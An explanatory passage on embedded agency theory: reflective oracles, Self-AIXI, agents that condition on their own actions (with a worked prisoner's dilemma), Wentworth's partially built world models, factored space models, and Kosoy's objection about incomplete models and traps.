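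Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that avoids this loop. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses for players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. The players' behaviour then approaches a Nash equilibrium. With Thompson sampling, this happens even if the players start without knowing the rules or that other players exist. However, all the players must share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture.

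### Universal agents that predict themselves

Researchers have used these tools to make AIXI part of the world it models. One variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future behaviour and, at each step, takes the action that looks best given that prediction. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) presents this self-prediction as a replacement for AIXI's search through all possible action sequences. The original argument that Self-AIXI eventually matches AIXI assumed that the agent's actual policy was among those it considered. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of policies for which this assumption holds, but do not prove another technical condition.

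Self-AIXI keeps separate models of itself and its environment, so it can't learn about other agents from its own choices. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent with a single model of both its actions and its observations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, this agent fails to learn an environment that only repeats each action back to it. Rescaling the model's probabilities so that they sum to one fixes the problem for all environments without randomness. The sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one.

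Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also combine the agent and its environment, in what they call a universe. After each action, the agent updates its belief about which universe it is in:

P(universe | action) ∝ P(universe) × P(action | universe)

Ortega and Braun's control rule leaves out the last factor to prevent self-delusion. Meulemans and colleagues keep it because an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

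Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent thinks that the other player is its copy with probability s, and otherwise cooperates half the time. It also starts out considering its own two actions equally likely in either case. Conditioning on its own action gives

- cooperate: 3 × (1 + s)/2 = 1.5 + 1.5s
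- defect: 5 × (1 − s)/2 + 1 × (1 + s)/2 = 3 − 2s

so it cooperates if s is above 3/7, or about 0.43. An agent that treated its action as an intervention would always defect.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple explanations favours universes with similar agents, since describing one program used twice takes less space than describing two. They prove that an agent's predictions become accurate if it gives some probability to its true universe. To meet this condition, they extend reflective oracles and develop an alternative, a universal predictor whose hypotheses can include universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

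This limits the danger of self-delusion, because an agent that keeps opening boxes at random will learn that it finds a frog half the time. The guarantee doesn't cover actions the agent never takes. For those, the theory requires only a probability above zero, which the agent can get, for instance, by considering a universe in which it acts at random. Suppose an agent gives this universe a probability of 1%, and in its other universe it goes right 0.1% of the time. If it supposes that it goes right, the probability of the random universe rises to 83%. Its estimate of what would happen if it went right therefore depends mostly on a universe it considers unlikely, much as in the cosmic ray example.

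### Building only part of the model

Universal agents also need unlimited computation, so they don't explain how an agent can be smaller than its world. Wentworth starts with an agent that is smaller than its world. He pictures a Bayesian agent whose world model is a program like the factorial one, made of small submodels that call one another. The agent runs a submodel only when it needs the result.

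An agent can likewise ignore most of its model when it learns and chooses. A person who sees a bird fly past the window learns almost nothing about the price of petrol, so most updates should stop after a few steps through the graph. To choose, the agent needs only the difference in expected utility between its options. A mouse that also cares about its nest and its young can ignore both when deciding which way to go, if neither depends on the direction, because the expected utility of going right is still higher by 0.40.

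The agent can also store values it has calculated. If the cheese moves, a stored value of 0.70 for going right will be out of date until the mouse updates it from its model. Wentworth suggests that such mismatches could explain some human inconsistencies without requiring changes to the rest of the Bayesian account.

The proposal is still a sketch. Wentworth considers passing updates through a large model an open problem, and the method saves memory only if the world has a lot of repeated structure. The method also works only if the effects of a choice fade with distance. But a copy or a predictor can connect the choice to a remote part of the model, and the agent must know about that connection before deciding what to ignore.

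### Decisions that consist of smaller events

A causal graph usually represents the agent's action as a single node. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) objects that in an accurate description, the action would arise from many transistors or neurons. Adding nodes for these parts creates a new difficulty, which Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues attribute in *Factored space models* (2024) to variables that are exact functions of other variables.

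Suppose three neurons in the mouse's brain vote, and the majority determines its direction D. The direction and a possible slip then determine its position X. Two independences hold:

- Given the direction, the individual votes carry no further information about the position.
- Given the votes, the direction carries no further information about the position, because the votes already determine it.

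D-separation would show both only if the graph did not connect the position to the votes or the direction. But the position depends on them, so no causal graph represents all three facts.

A factored space model describes the situation with independent factors, here the three votes and the slip. Every other variable is a function of these factors. The history of a variable is, roughly, the smallest set of factors needed to compute it, allowing for any dependence between factors that conditioning creates. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

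The direction's history is the three votes, and the position's history is the votes and the slip. These histories overlap, so the two variables can be dependent. Once the direction is known, the position depends only on the slip, while the votes' history contains only the votes. Once the votes are known, the direction is fixed, so its history is empty. The model gives the right answer in all three cases.

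Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent under every distribution in which the factors are independent. This extends the corresponding theorem about d-separation. A factored space can hold a detailed and a simple description of a system at once, whereas causal abstraction translates between separate models. So far the theory covers finite sets of outcomes. A modeller can use it to describe a decision together with the neurons involved, but not to work out what the agent should do.

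### Kosoy's objection

Wentworth sees opening the black box called an "agent" as the central idea of embedded agency. He thinks the core problem is how a simplified map inside the agent relates to the detailed world that contains it. In an online exchange, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that opening the box is a useful way to think about these problems and proposes solving them with incomplete models and a correct treatment of traps.

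An incomplete model specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open, so it can be true and still fit inside the agent. For example, the mouse might know only that the cheese is on the right at least 80% of the time. The worst-case success rate is then 65% for going right and 25% for going left, so a cautious mouse goes right without needing a full model of the kitchen.

A trap is a mistake that the agent can't undo. Traps are a problem for agents that learn by occasionally trying every action. If one direction leads to a hole in the ice and the mouse tries it on 1% of its moves, it has a 63% chance of falling in within 100 moves.

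Kosoy also points out that quantum physics doesn't fit an ordinary causal graph of the world at the smallest scale. Wentworth replies that a graph can represent the whole quantum state as one variable that changes over time. Kosoy answers that such a graph is just a chain and doesn't show how the world is made of parts.

Kosoy's objection has some merit in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent goes wrong by constructing a proof about its own source code. An agent that learned only from experience wouldn't construct that proof, but it would still need a way to estimate the results of actions it has never taken. If one of those actions might be a trap, the agent can't safely find out by trying it.
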